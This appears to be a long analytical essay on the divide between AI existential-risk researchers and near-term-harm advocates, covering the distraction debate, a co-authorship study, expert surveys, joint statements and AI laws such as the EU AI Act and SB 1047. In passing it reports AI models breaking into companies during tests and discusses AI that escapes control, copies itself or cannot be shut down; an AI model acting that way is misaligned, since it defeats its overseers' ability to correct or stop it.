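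In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues set out the premises of the distraction argument and assessed them. On their reading, critics hold that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. Critics then infer that these effects distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues found the claims "largely unsupported". They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge in investment, and they cite evidence that AI ethics organisations kept their funding and that public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew.

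Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so he is hardly neutral, but the demand for evidence of cause and effect is fair, and it applies to both sides. Funding for AI ethics has held steady, so talk of extinction did not stop it, but the funding might have grown faster without that talk. The paper also acknowledges that there may be trade-offs. Removing prejudice from training data, for example, might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover, so a laboratory with a fixed budget would have to choose between the two.

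Lawmakers face a similar choice about how to use their time, because hearings and summits are limited in length. The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 emphasised existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues defend this by comparing it to climate summits, which focus on global warming rather than habitat loss. The comparison may justify the agenda, but it also implies that present harms came second at the summit.

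Legislatures have time to deal with both present harms and the risk of extinction. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Margaret Mitchell (2024) testified before members of the US Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2024, asking for standards that record where media comes from and for ways to compensate or otherwise help people whom AI has harmed. She and her co-authors had made similar demands in their reply to the pause letter. These examples don't show how lawmakers divided their time, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that talk of extinction shut out present harms.

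### Whether it helps the companies

Gebru told the Guardian in May 2023 that companies build systems with certain characteristics for profit, and that talking as though the systems were the problem "takes the attention away from real harms" (Pringle, 2023, in Fortune). An essay in Flux argued that warning of a hypothetical threat costs AI's makers far less than dealing with the harm they already do. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, in *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause on training*, thought the pause letter drew attention away from the regulation and enforcement needed "in the here and now", while Google and Microsoft were poised to dominate the market.

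This suspicion fits the May statement much better than the pause letter. Executives could sign the statement without changing anything, but the pause would have stopped their most important projects. Musk is an awkward case, since he signed the letter and was soon planning a rival to OpenAI. Tegmark called the idea of a plot against competitors "hilarious" and said Musk had no part in drafting the letter.

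Swoboda and colleagues reply that industries usually play down the dangers of their products, as tobacco and energy companies did. The comparison is imperfect, because warning that a product may become powerful enough to end the world can also advertise it. Newsom's veto of the bill on catastrophic risk is better evidence for their side. He objected that it could burden California's AI companies, so fear of catastrophe evidently threatened the industry once legislators acted on it.

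Executives have also had reasons to use the distraction argument. Ng was at Baidu when he made it, and Nick Clegg made a similar case while running global affairs at Meta. In 2017 Ng complained that hype about evil AI was being used to "whitewash" job losses, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017). By 2026 he was playing down fears about jobs too, the newsletter The AI Corner reported. A company can escape regulation by pointing to distant dangers, or by dismissing them and then doing little about present ones.

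Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres took the attack on longtermism further in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they connect to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that these movements inspired both the effort to build AGI and the fear of it. Torres had told Popular Science, in *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, that longtermists promoted AGI as "this messianic thing", that billionaires and companies believed them, and that the longtermists were now "freaking out" about the speed of progress. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh replied in 2023, soon after the acronym appeared, that it treats quarrelling movements as a single conspiracy and leaves out their left-wing members. The origins of an idea also cannot show whether a machine will be dangerous. The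 claim that warnings helped to create the race to build AGI is a separate one, and it is more troubling for existential risk researchers because it could be true even if all the dangers they feared were real.

### The complaint in the other direction

Existential risk researchers say that for years theirs was the subject people refused to discuss. They have a good case for the period before 2023. The AAAI panel of 2009 dismissed the danger without publishing its reasons, and Ng's joke about Mars let his listeners avoid considering Bostrom's argument. Yampolskiy went further and proposed ways to reduce scepticism among AI researchers, which treats their disagreement as a problem to fix.

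By the end of 2023 the complaint was harder to defend. Officials in the White House and Downing Street had taken up the question of extinction. In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, Ng called the proposed pause ill-advised but conceded that "AI doomsayers" had done much better than optimists at framing the story of progress in AI.

Some existential risk advocates have since claimed too much in reply. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* tested public opinion, but a LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, treats it as showing that the whole distraction claim "simply is not true". The critic of Nature's editorial argues more carefully in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. That is a sound reason to keep extinction on the agenda,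 but it does not settle how many of a regulator's staff should work on it while people are still losing benefits to faulty software. The Future of Life Institute now does some of the work on present harms itself. In March 2026 it announced a partnership with Florida's state agencies to train crisis counsellors and collect reports of harm from AI companion apps.

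## How separate the research communities are, and proposals to join them

Open letters show only what a few prominent people think of one another. Co-authorship of papers is one way to tell whether researchers on the two sides work together.

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Four conferences cover AI in general, five cover language processing, and three specialise in ethics or safety. They searched the papers for 114 terms typical of safety research, such as "reward hacking" and "existential risk", and 102 typical of ethics research, such as "algorithmic bias" and "worker surveillance". A language model then discarded papers that used the terms but were mainly about something else, which left 6,442.

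Roytburg and Miller classified papers that matched only safety terms as safety, those that matched only ethics terms as ethics, and those that matched both as mixed. They labeled each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers. Their network excludes the 78% of authors who had only one paper.

| | Safety | Ethics | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 (45%) | 2,959 (46%) | 609 (9%) | 6,442 |
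| Authors with at least two papers | 1,233 (27%) | 1,003 (22%) | 2,328 (51%) | 4,564 |

They then measured homophily, the tendency to work with people like oneself, as the share of co-author links that join two members of the same group. The share was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than either group's because a link between the groups lowers both groups' figures but counts only once in the total.

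To check that this was not chance, Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with two kinds of scrambled network (null models). One kept every link but shuffled the labels among the authors, and the other kept each author's number of links but changed whom the links led to. They ran each version 1,000 times, and the real network was more divided than chance could plausibly explain. With two groups of similar size, random pairing would put about half the links inside a group.

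Removing the 400 authors with the most co-authors raised homophily to 90.7%, so the best-connected researchers account for a disproportionate share of the co-authorship between the two communities.

### What the 83.1% counts

Roytburg and Miller write that over four-fifths of collaborations are between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". That is hard to believe when half the authors are mixed. They don't explain how the mixed authors entered the calculation, but their figures allow a deduction. Let *a* be the number of links between two safety authors, *b* the number between two ethics authors, and *c* the number between one of each. If the study counted no other links, then

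*a*/(*a* + *c*) = 0.735 and *b*/(*b* + *c*) = 0.682

This makes *a* about 2.77 times *c*, and *b* about 2.14 times *c*. The overall share is 4.92/5.92, or 83.1%, exactly the published figure. The same calculation reproduces the overall figures after each round of removals to within a tenth of a point, so the study's link count apparently had no third category.

But the study can't have left out the mixed authors. If an author who had used only safety terms wrote a paper with one who had used only ethics terms, that paper would make at least one of them mixed. Without mixed authors, *c* would therefore be zero and homophily would be 100%. The study must have assigned mixed authors to one side or the other, perhaps according to which terms they used more. The 83.1% therefore includes many people who do some of both, and is weaker evidence of isolation than the paper's wording suggests.

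Some of the clustering is also an artifact of the method, because the same papers determine both the authors' labels and the links between them. Suppose a coin toss decided whether each paper was about safety or ethics, every author had written three papers, and any two co-authors had shared just one. If each author were assigned to the side with more of their papers, co-authors would be on the same side 62.5% of the time, even if nobody chose co-authors for their views. Shuffling the labels among authors does not correct for this.

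The paper's other headline finding is weaker. Its abstract attributes more than 85% of the connections between the groups to just 5% of papers, but the underlying table is about authors. It looks at the shortest chains of co-authors that connect a safety researcher to an ethics researcher, and gives the share that pass through the 5% of authors with the most co-authors:

| Leading authors removed | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
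|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

Shuffling the labels barely changes the first figure, so most of this concentration exists because some researchers have far more co-authors than others, whatever they study. Roytburg and Miller also call the connections fragile and write that the connections collapse much faster than in the scrambled networks, but on this measure the real network declined slightly less than the shuffled one and much less than the rewired one.

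Their count of author pairs within five steps of each other is more informative. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were that close, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were random. But the figure was 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers and 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, so ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another. This looks more like one fairly connected field beside several scattered groups than like two camps.

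The safety group also probably does not consist of existential risk researchers. The list of safety terms includes "interpretability" and "prompt injection", and one example of a safety paper in the language model's instructions was a method for making chatbots produce less harmful content. An engineer who stops a chatbot from writing racist abuse could easily count as a safety researcher. In a test, the word lists had false positive rates of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. The language model removed most of the irrelevant papers, but the labels still depended on the lists.

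The study leaves out journals and preprints, so it misses much of the writing on existential risk and most of the writing on autonomous weapons. Arms control scholars barely appear in it. If one of them presented a paper at these conferences on "meaningful human control" and the "AI arms race", it would count as mixed, because the first phrase is on the ethics list and the second is on the safety list.

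### Training, money and beliefs

Researchers may cluster partly because they enter the field by different routes. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows debates on online forums about how to do the most good. The student then takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on the same forums in the evenings. The paper calls people on this path an "epistemic community" because they share values and ways of producing knowledge. It argues that the community sustains itself through forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions.

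Money helped the community grow. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, committed large sums to effective altruist and longtermist causes through the FTX Future Fund. The fund dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt, but Ahmed and colleagues found that the community was still thriving.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building their own intellectual world, researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's baggage but perhaps lost some of its strengths. This is plausible, but Ahmed and colleagues studied only one community, so their work can't show whether it is more closed than the community of fairness researchers, who also have their own conferences and reading lists.

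The best recent evidence about beliefs comes from a small survey reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Field emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience and received 111 responses, which formed two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves. People in the other saw it as an uncontrollable agent, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Even so, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought such risks were generally overstated.

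Field suspects that sceptics are often unfamiliar with the arguments rather than opposed to them. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. Among those who knew about "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

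Other results in the survey count against this explanation. Respondents who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Even that correlation may arise because people who are already worried learn the vocabulary. Respondents also read a short text, in some cases Russell's account of the problem, and their opinions hardly changed, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test. Only about a tenth of the respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

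Field did not ask about bias, surveillance or wrongful decisions, which is a bigger problem for anyone studying the split. Someone who sees AI as a tool may be relaxed about it or may think that bad tools are already ruining lives, so near-term harm advocates don't clearly belong in either of Field's clusters. Some respondents raised such concerns in their comments. One thought the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", and another worried about harms that build up slowly, including inequality and military confrontations brought on by autonomous weapons.

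### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

One way to remove the boundary between the communities would be to define AI safety broadly enough to cover both. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a definition that counts any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI as safety research. ProPublica's study of COMPAS would then qualify. They find this definition simple and appealing, but at odds with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their own field.

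In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, proposed reconciling the factions focused on near-term and long-term AI. He thought the important division was between people who build AI out of intellectual interest and people who want it to benefit society, which would put both factions on the same side. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2019 that the split was a mistake because the two sets of concerns were connected. The factions were still divided in 2023, when the pause letter led them to argue more publicly than before.

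Stix and Maas (2021) made a more modest proposal in *Bridging the Gap*. They borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people settle on a rule while leaving open why it is right. Such agreements suit cases where a practical problem is urgent and the underlying disagreement is unlikely to end soon. Their best-known example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

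They expected a united group to have more influence on governments than several quarrelling ones, and cited historical cases in support. In the 1950s and 1960s, technical and social scientists who opposed missile defences largely agreed on concrete policy goals, won over officials, and helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, had a bitter public dispute in 2003 that reduced their field to a caricature. A few chosen cases cannot show that unity caused the success, but they make the expectation reasonable.

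Stix and Maas suggested four subjects on which the two sides could cooperate:

- norms for publishing AI research that others might misuse
- international rules on military AI
- protection of public debate from AI-made disinformation
- limits on technology that lets authorities or companies shape what people see and value

On the last of these, for example, one side might worry about companies that profit from surveillance, and the other about a generation that uses AI to make its own values permanent.

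Cooperation has lasted longest on military AI, where it began years before Stix and Maas wrote. The Future of Life Institute and Stop Killer Robots still wanted binding rules in Geneva in November 2026. On disinformation, the pause letter and its critics' reply both called for ways to trace synthetic media, so the two sides had the agreement on measures that Stix and Maas hoped for. They still quarrelled, because the critics considered talk of powerful digital minds harmful in itself, and it is hard to keep an agreement that sets reasons aside when one side objects to the other stating its reasons in public.

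Stix and Maas acknowledged weaknesses in their proposal. An agreement might cut short a discussion that would have led to a better policy. It might also be as vague as "responsible AI development", which would commit nobody to anything. They preferred measures as specific as a certification scheme with named tests.

They also warned that such agreements can be brittle. Half of a coalition might want to ban autonomous weapons because machines mistake civilians for soldiers, and the other half because accurate machines would make massacres easier. If a weapon appears that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do, the first half loses its reason for the ban while the second half's reason becomes stronger. A coalition that had never discussed its reasons would not anticipate this.

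Roytburg and Miller would rather have safety and ethics researchers work together. They propose tests that require a model both to resist manipulation by its users and to treat social groups fairly, and conference tracks that accept only papers written jointly by technical and social scientists. They also suggest that ethics researchers could audit models for bias with the tools safety researchers use to examine a model's internals. They presented the work at the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose mission is to combine safety and ethics, and pointed out that even the conference's call for papers put the two subjects in separate tracks.

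### Shared ground in 2025 and 2026

People who had been arguing about forecasts produced a more detailed list of agreements. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and rapidly becomes superintelligent. The same month, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI is better compared to electricity or the internet than to a new species. They later explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find.

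That November all five signed *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), based on a first draft by Nicholas Carlini. It grew out of a July workshop where Carlini, Kapoor and Larsen looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. The text lists eleven points of agreement. The two central ones concern "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best people can do, but faster and more cheaply. All five agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that the world will not be normal at all if it arrives within a decade.

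They all expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. In theoretical computer science, the 3-SAT result of October 2026 proved that forecast wrong within a year. Their expectation that AI would keep failing at some simple tasks was better founded. They said they would not be much surprised if in 2029 it still could not reliably book a flight to Paris, and the repeated mistakes that Google's researchers found on easy questions in 2026 are consistent with that expectation.

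The policy points depend less on forecasts. The five wanted independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and governments that understand the industry. They agreed that nobody has solved the problem of making AI behave as people intend, and that rapid progress made in secret would be dangerous. They also agreed that current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems, including nuclear weapons and government decision-making. This rule would guard against both systems too unreliable for the job and systems that pursued their own aims. But the *AI 2027* group added that it might make sense to hand over important decisions once developers had rigorously shown a system to be safe.

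The joint text is closer to what Stix and Maas had in mind than anything the signatories and critics of the pause letter produced, but it reconciles a narrower pair of groups. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier written mainly about AI's present effects, yet none of the eleven points is about discrimination, labour or surveillance.

A year later Kapoor and Narayanan described the debate again, this time without the *AI 2027* group. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sorts people by whether they take seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the things that slow its effects, such as regulation and organisations' habits. It places many AI executives among those who see only the power, along with some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology because they too expect it to overcome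 every obstacle. People who see only the obstacles treat existing institutions as fixed and try to protect them from disruption.

In the essay, Kapoor and colleagues complain that too few people do both, and that this has left the other groups polarised. In medicine, for example, one group expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and the other replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to ask how trials could safely become faster. They also want society to become more resilient to AI's risks, because they expect powerful models to remain widely available and do not want to rely on making each one safe. The essay announced their new research organisation, STABL, so it presents one group's agenda rather than an agreement between the factions.

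Its chart improves on "near-term" and "long-term" because it has a place for people who take powerful AI seriously but don't expect it to overwhelm everything else. But it fits near-term harm advocates badly. The laws that Gebru, Bender and their co-authors asked for in 2023 would change existing institutions rather than preserve them. Neither of the chart's questions covers who gains when the technology works. A warehouse worker who objects to an accurate timer may have no doubts about what AI can do, and may wish it faced more obstacles.

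## Where the groups allied or clashed over AI laws

A warehouse worker with an accurate timer needs a different law from a claimant whose benefits depend on a faulty formula, and neither law would do much about a superintelligence. Lawmakers have mostly chosen among six tools, which suit some dangers much better than others:

| Tool | Harm from incapable systems | Harm from capable systems |
|---|---|---|
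| Rules by use (duties for AI in hiring, welfare or policing) | Reach a crude formula as easily as an advanced model | Can miss a general model that has no fixed use |
| Proof that a product works | Keeps broken products off the market | Does little, since effective surveillance would pass |
| Liability | Compensates victims who can prove what went wrong | Deters ordinary damage, but nobody could pay for a catastrophe |
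| Capability or compute thresholds | Miss small, simple systems | Pick out the most powerful models, until the threshold goes out of date |
| Licensing | Helps if applicants must show how often the system errs | Helps if the regulator can recognise a danger before release |
| Bans | Suit tasks that no system can do properly | Suit uses or machines that people do not want at all, if lawmakers can define them |

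A compute threshold applies a law only to models whose training took more than a set number of calculations. Regulators like it because they can estimate that number before anyone knows what the model can do. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that has since changed, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It addresses "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

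MiDAS, the Michigan program that falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment fraud, would fail nearly every part of this test. It was far too small, and its harm would have reached $1 billion only if each case had cost the accused $50,000. The harm also came from thousands of separate decisions rather than a single incident. An earlier draft did not require a single incident, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out, but MiDAS would still have been too small to qualify.

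Rules based on how a system is used have the opposite gap, because they depend on a stated purpose, such as ranking job applicants, and the developer of a general model can truthfully say that the model has no particular purpose. The model may also do damage before any customer has used it, as Anthropic's models did when they broke into real companies during tests.

Computing thresholds also become less effective as methods improve. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. An ability that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations now would take 10²⁶ in two years, and a developer could then reach it without triggering the law. The July bill required officials to consider these efficiency gains but allowed them only to raise the threshold, which would make the problem worse.

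### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, regulated AI almost entirely by how it was used. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by governments, and imposed duties on "high-risk" uses, including hiring, policing and public benefits. The draft did not make clear how it applied to models that could do many things.

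That same year, the Future of Life Institute asked for general-purpose AI to be covered. It expected such systems to become more common and more powerful. It also argued that exempting the developers would leave smaller European firms responsible for faults in models they could not inspect or repair.

In April 2023, the AI Now Institute published a brief demanding that the EU's AI Act cover general-purpose AI models, as the Future of Life Institute had also demanded. More than 50 researchers and organisations supported the brief, including Gebru, who two weeks earlier had joined Bender and other co-authors in attacking the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. The brief's supporters argued that these models had already caused harm, such as by reproducing the prejudices in their training data, and that only the company that made a model could correct some of its faults. They also feared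 that developers would use a standard disclaimer to pass all legal responsibility to their customers.

The two sides disagreed about whether powerful AI threatened humanity, but they agreed that the law should bind developers, because both thought developers made the decisions that mattered.

Their opponents were companies and some of the largest member states. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of legal duties for developers of these models. France and Germany each had a promising AI company to protect. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the EU "scrambled" to fit generative models into the act. That is a fair description of the governments, but campaigners had raised the issue before ChatGPT existed.

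The final EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, inform the businesses that build on them, and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must then also test it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The act's explanatory text includes both groups' concerns in its list of possible systemic risks, such as models that copy themselves or escape human control, and harmful bias and discrimination.

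In practice, the EU AI Act has served the groups less evenly. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The duties for most high-risk uses were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months. People whom a faulty benefits system might harm would then wait longer for protection. Arms control campaigners gained nothing from the act because it exempts systems used only for military purposes.

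### The Bletchley summit

Britain held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, during the last weeks of the EU negotiations. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak wanted it to focus on "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general models, and on dangers such as misuse by terrorists and loss of control.

Two days before the UK's AI Safety Summit opened in November 2023, more than 100 organisations and individuals called it a missed opportunity in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The Trades Union Congress, Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, which campaigns to give communities a say over data, organised the letter. The signatories complained that large technology companies had too much influence over the event, while the workers and communities most affected by AI had hardly any. As examples of those affected, they cited people fired by an algorithm or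 unfairly profiled for a loan because of their postcode. They did not deny that there were future risks, and argued that tackling present harms would help governments prepare for those risks.

Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, made a similar point in London on the summit's first day. If a faulty algorithm removes an elderly man from his healthcare plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?"

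Both the AI Now Institute and the Future of Life Institute attended, so the guest list was broader than the letter might suggest, but Sunak set the agenda. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the EU mentioned fairness, bias and privacy before turning to the "catastrophic" harm that frontier models might do. The declaration had no legal force. The main practical step that accompanied it was Britain's new AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models. In February 2025 a new government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

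That decision supports the protesters' fear that an institution set up around extreme risks would neglect everyday ones, though American policy had also changed by then and Britain wanted to stay close to it. The quarrel was hard to avoid because a two-day meeting with about 100 guests could include only a limited number of subjects and people. Negotiators working on the AI Act could add provisions on bias without removing those on loss of control.

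### California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely. The state could have sued developers over "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

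SB 1047's three sponsors came from both inside and outside the existential risk community. One was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had released the one-sentence statement on extinction. Another, Economic Security California Action, campaigns on economic inequality. The third, Encode Justice, is a youth organisation that began in 2020 by fighting a California ballot measure to replace cash bail with risk scores like those COMPAS produces. Its later support for SB 1047 shows that activists could take up catastrophic risk without giving up their work on faulty algorithms. Hinton, Bengio and Russell backed the bill, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose members had their own reasons to want AI companies regulated.

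OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. So did Andrew Ng and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who thought it would punish developers for what others did with their models and discourage them from sharing models openly. Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren made an argument common among near-term harm advocates, writing that the bill was skewed towards hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones, including discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs.

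Newsom's veto message in September 2024 also drew on the argument for regulating AI by how it is used. He objected that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He added that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

These were real weaknesses in a compute threshold, but a governor who wanted rules based on how AI is used could have signed some. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed the "No Robo Bosses" bill, which would have required employers to tell workers when software made decisions about discipline or dismissal and to have a person review those decisions. He called its requirements too broad. His record is mixed, because he did sign narrower laws on particular harms. But the warehouse worker gained no protection from either veto, and an argument about present harms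 had helped defeat a bill on catastrophic harms without producing a replacement.

Two weeks before rejecting the workplace bill, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the controversy over SB 1047 helped shift state bills away from liability and towards transparency. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

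### The attempt to stop states from regulating AI

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. Supporters argued that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. The provision covered AI models, AI systems and "automated decision systems", so it would have blocked a state law on bail scores as well as one on superintelligence.

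Because the ban was so broad, many different groups opposed it. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors objected. More than 140 organisations, including civil rights groups and labour unions, warned in a letter that companies would be accountable to nobody even if they knowingly designed a harmful algorithm. The Future of Life Institute and Encode (formerly Encode Justice) also campaigned against the ban. Amodei thought it too blunt for a technology that was changing so fast. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the budget bill without noticing the clause, said she would otherwise have voted against the bill.

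Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that senators had rewritten the proposed moratorium on state AI laws so that states would have to comply to get certain federal broadband money. They hoped this would satisfy the rules on what a budget bill may contain. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, briefly agreed to a five-year version with exceptions, then withdrew her support because she thought technology companies could still exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

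The vote margin exaggerates the coalition's strength. Ted Cruz, the ban's main advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it after his deal with Blackburn collapsed. The coalition also hadn't agreed on any rules it wanted. Its members wanted quite different ones, so saving the states' power to make rules suited them.

That December, President Trump instead used an executive order to tell federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws. Tech Policy Press's list of criticisms included an article by Leah Frazier on what the order got wrong about civil rights.

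The coalition faced a harder test in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It offered federal rules on catastrophic risk and would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Existential risk advocates could have had much of what they wanted, but near-term harm advocates would have borne some of the losses.

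Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft federal framework's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, ArcaMax reported. But he opposed overriding state laws, which he said did far more for child safety and consumers. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but "net-negative as written" because it overrode so many state laws.

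Public Citizen, a consumer organisation, was much harsher. Its counsel J.B. Branch told Gizmodo that the draft did nothing about algorithmic discrimination, consumer fraud, AI companions or deepfakes while taking away the states' means of dealing with them. His criticism was partly overstated. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan shows that the draft would have doubled the maximum fines for several kinds of fraud, with heavier penalties when criminals used AI. DLA Piper's *US Federal* adds that the draft would have left laws on chatbots and other deployed products alone. But the draft could have blocked state laws that put duties on developers, possibly including a requirement to test a model for bias before selling it.

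The safety groups' refusal was partly self-interested, since the draft would probably also have overridden the new frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would mostly have affected laws that existential risk researchers cared about. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but generally left states in charge of how people deploy and use AI. Some advocates of AI safeguards accepted these terms. The Alliance for a Better Future called the bill "a serious step forward", according to Capitol Releases.

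Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators were negotiating a bill in September that included another override of state laws, along with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models.

### Two joint calls in 2025

The Global Call for AI Red Lines appeared on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people, including Hinton, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and Russell's research centre at Berkeley organised the call.

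The call itself did not say where the lines should be. Its organisers offered examples separately. They did not credit the examples to any group, but most of them match demands that one group had been making for years:

| Suggested red line | Who had been asking for something like it |
|---|---|
| No AI control of nuclear weapons | Arms control campaigners, who opposed nuclear arms on unmanned vehicles in 2009 |
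| No lethal autonomous weapons | Arms control campaigners, later joined by existential risk researchers |
| No mass surveillance or social scoring | Near-term harm advocates |
| No AI that passes itself off as a person | Near-term harm advocates and the pause letter's signatories, who both wanted AI-made media to be identifiable |
| No help with weapons of mass destruction | Mainly existential risk researchers |
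| No uncontrolled release of AI that attacks computer systems | Existential risk researchers and computer security specialists |
| No AI that copies itself without permission | Existential risk researchers |
| No AI that people cannot shut down | Existential risk researchers |

Every group could find something to support in the list of red lines, but nearly all the examples concern machines that do something effectively. No red line forbids a program from wrongly ending someone's benefits. Such a rule would be hard to write, because every system makes some mistakes, and the rule would have to specify how many are too many and who must correct them. Near-term harm advocates who care mostly about surveillance could support the list more easily than those who care mostly about faulty decisions.

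The American government wanted no such agreement, and two days after the launch Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. Of these subjects, governments have made the most progress on autonomous weapons, but they will reach the call's deadline with only a promise, made in Geneva, of an instrument.

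A month later the Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, along with former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser, Susan Rice.

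Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis had signed the less demanding sentence about extinction in 2023, but they did not sign this call to ban superintelligence. Amodei and Musk did not sign it either. Gebru and Bender were also not among the prominent signatories. The preamble listed economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom, civil liberties and dignity before extinction, in an attempt to widen the statement's appeal. But someone who thinks superintelligence is a marketing term has little reason to sign a call to ban it.

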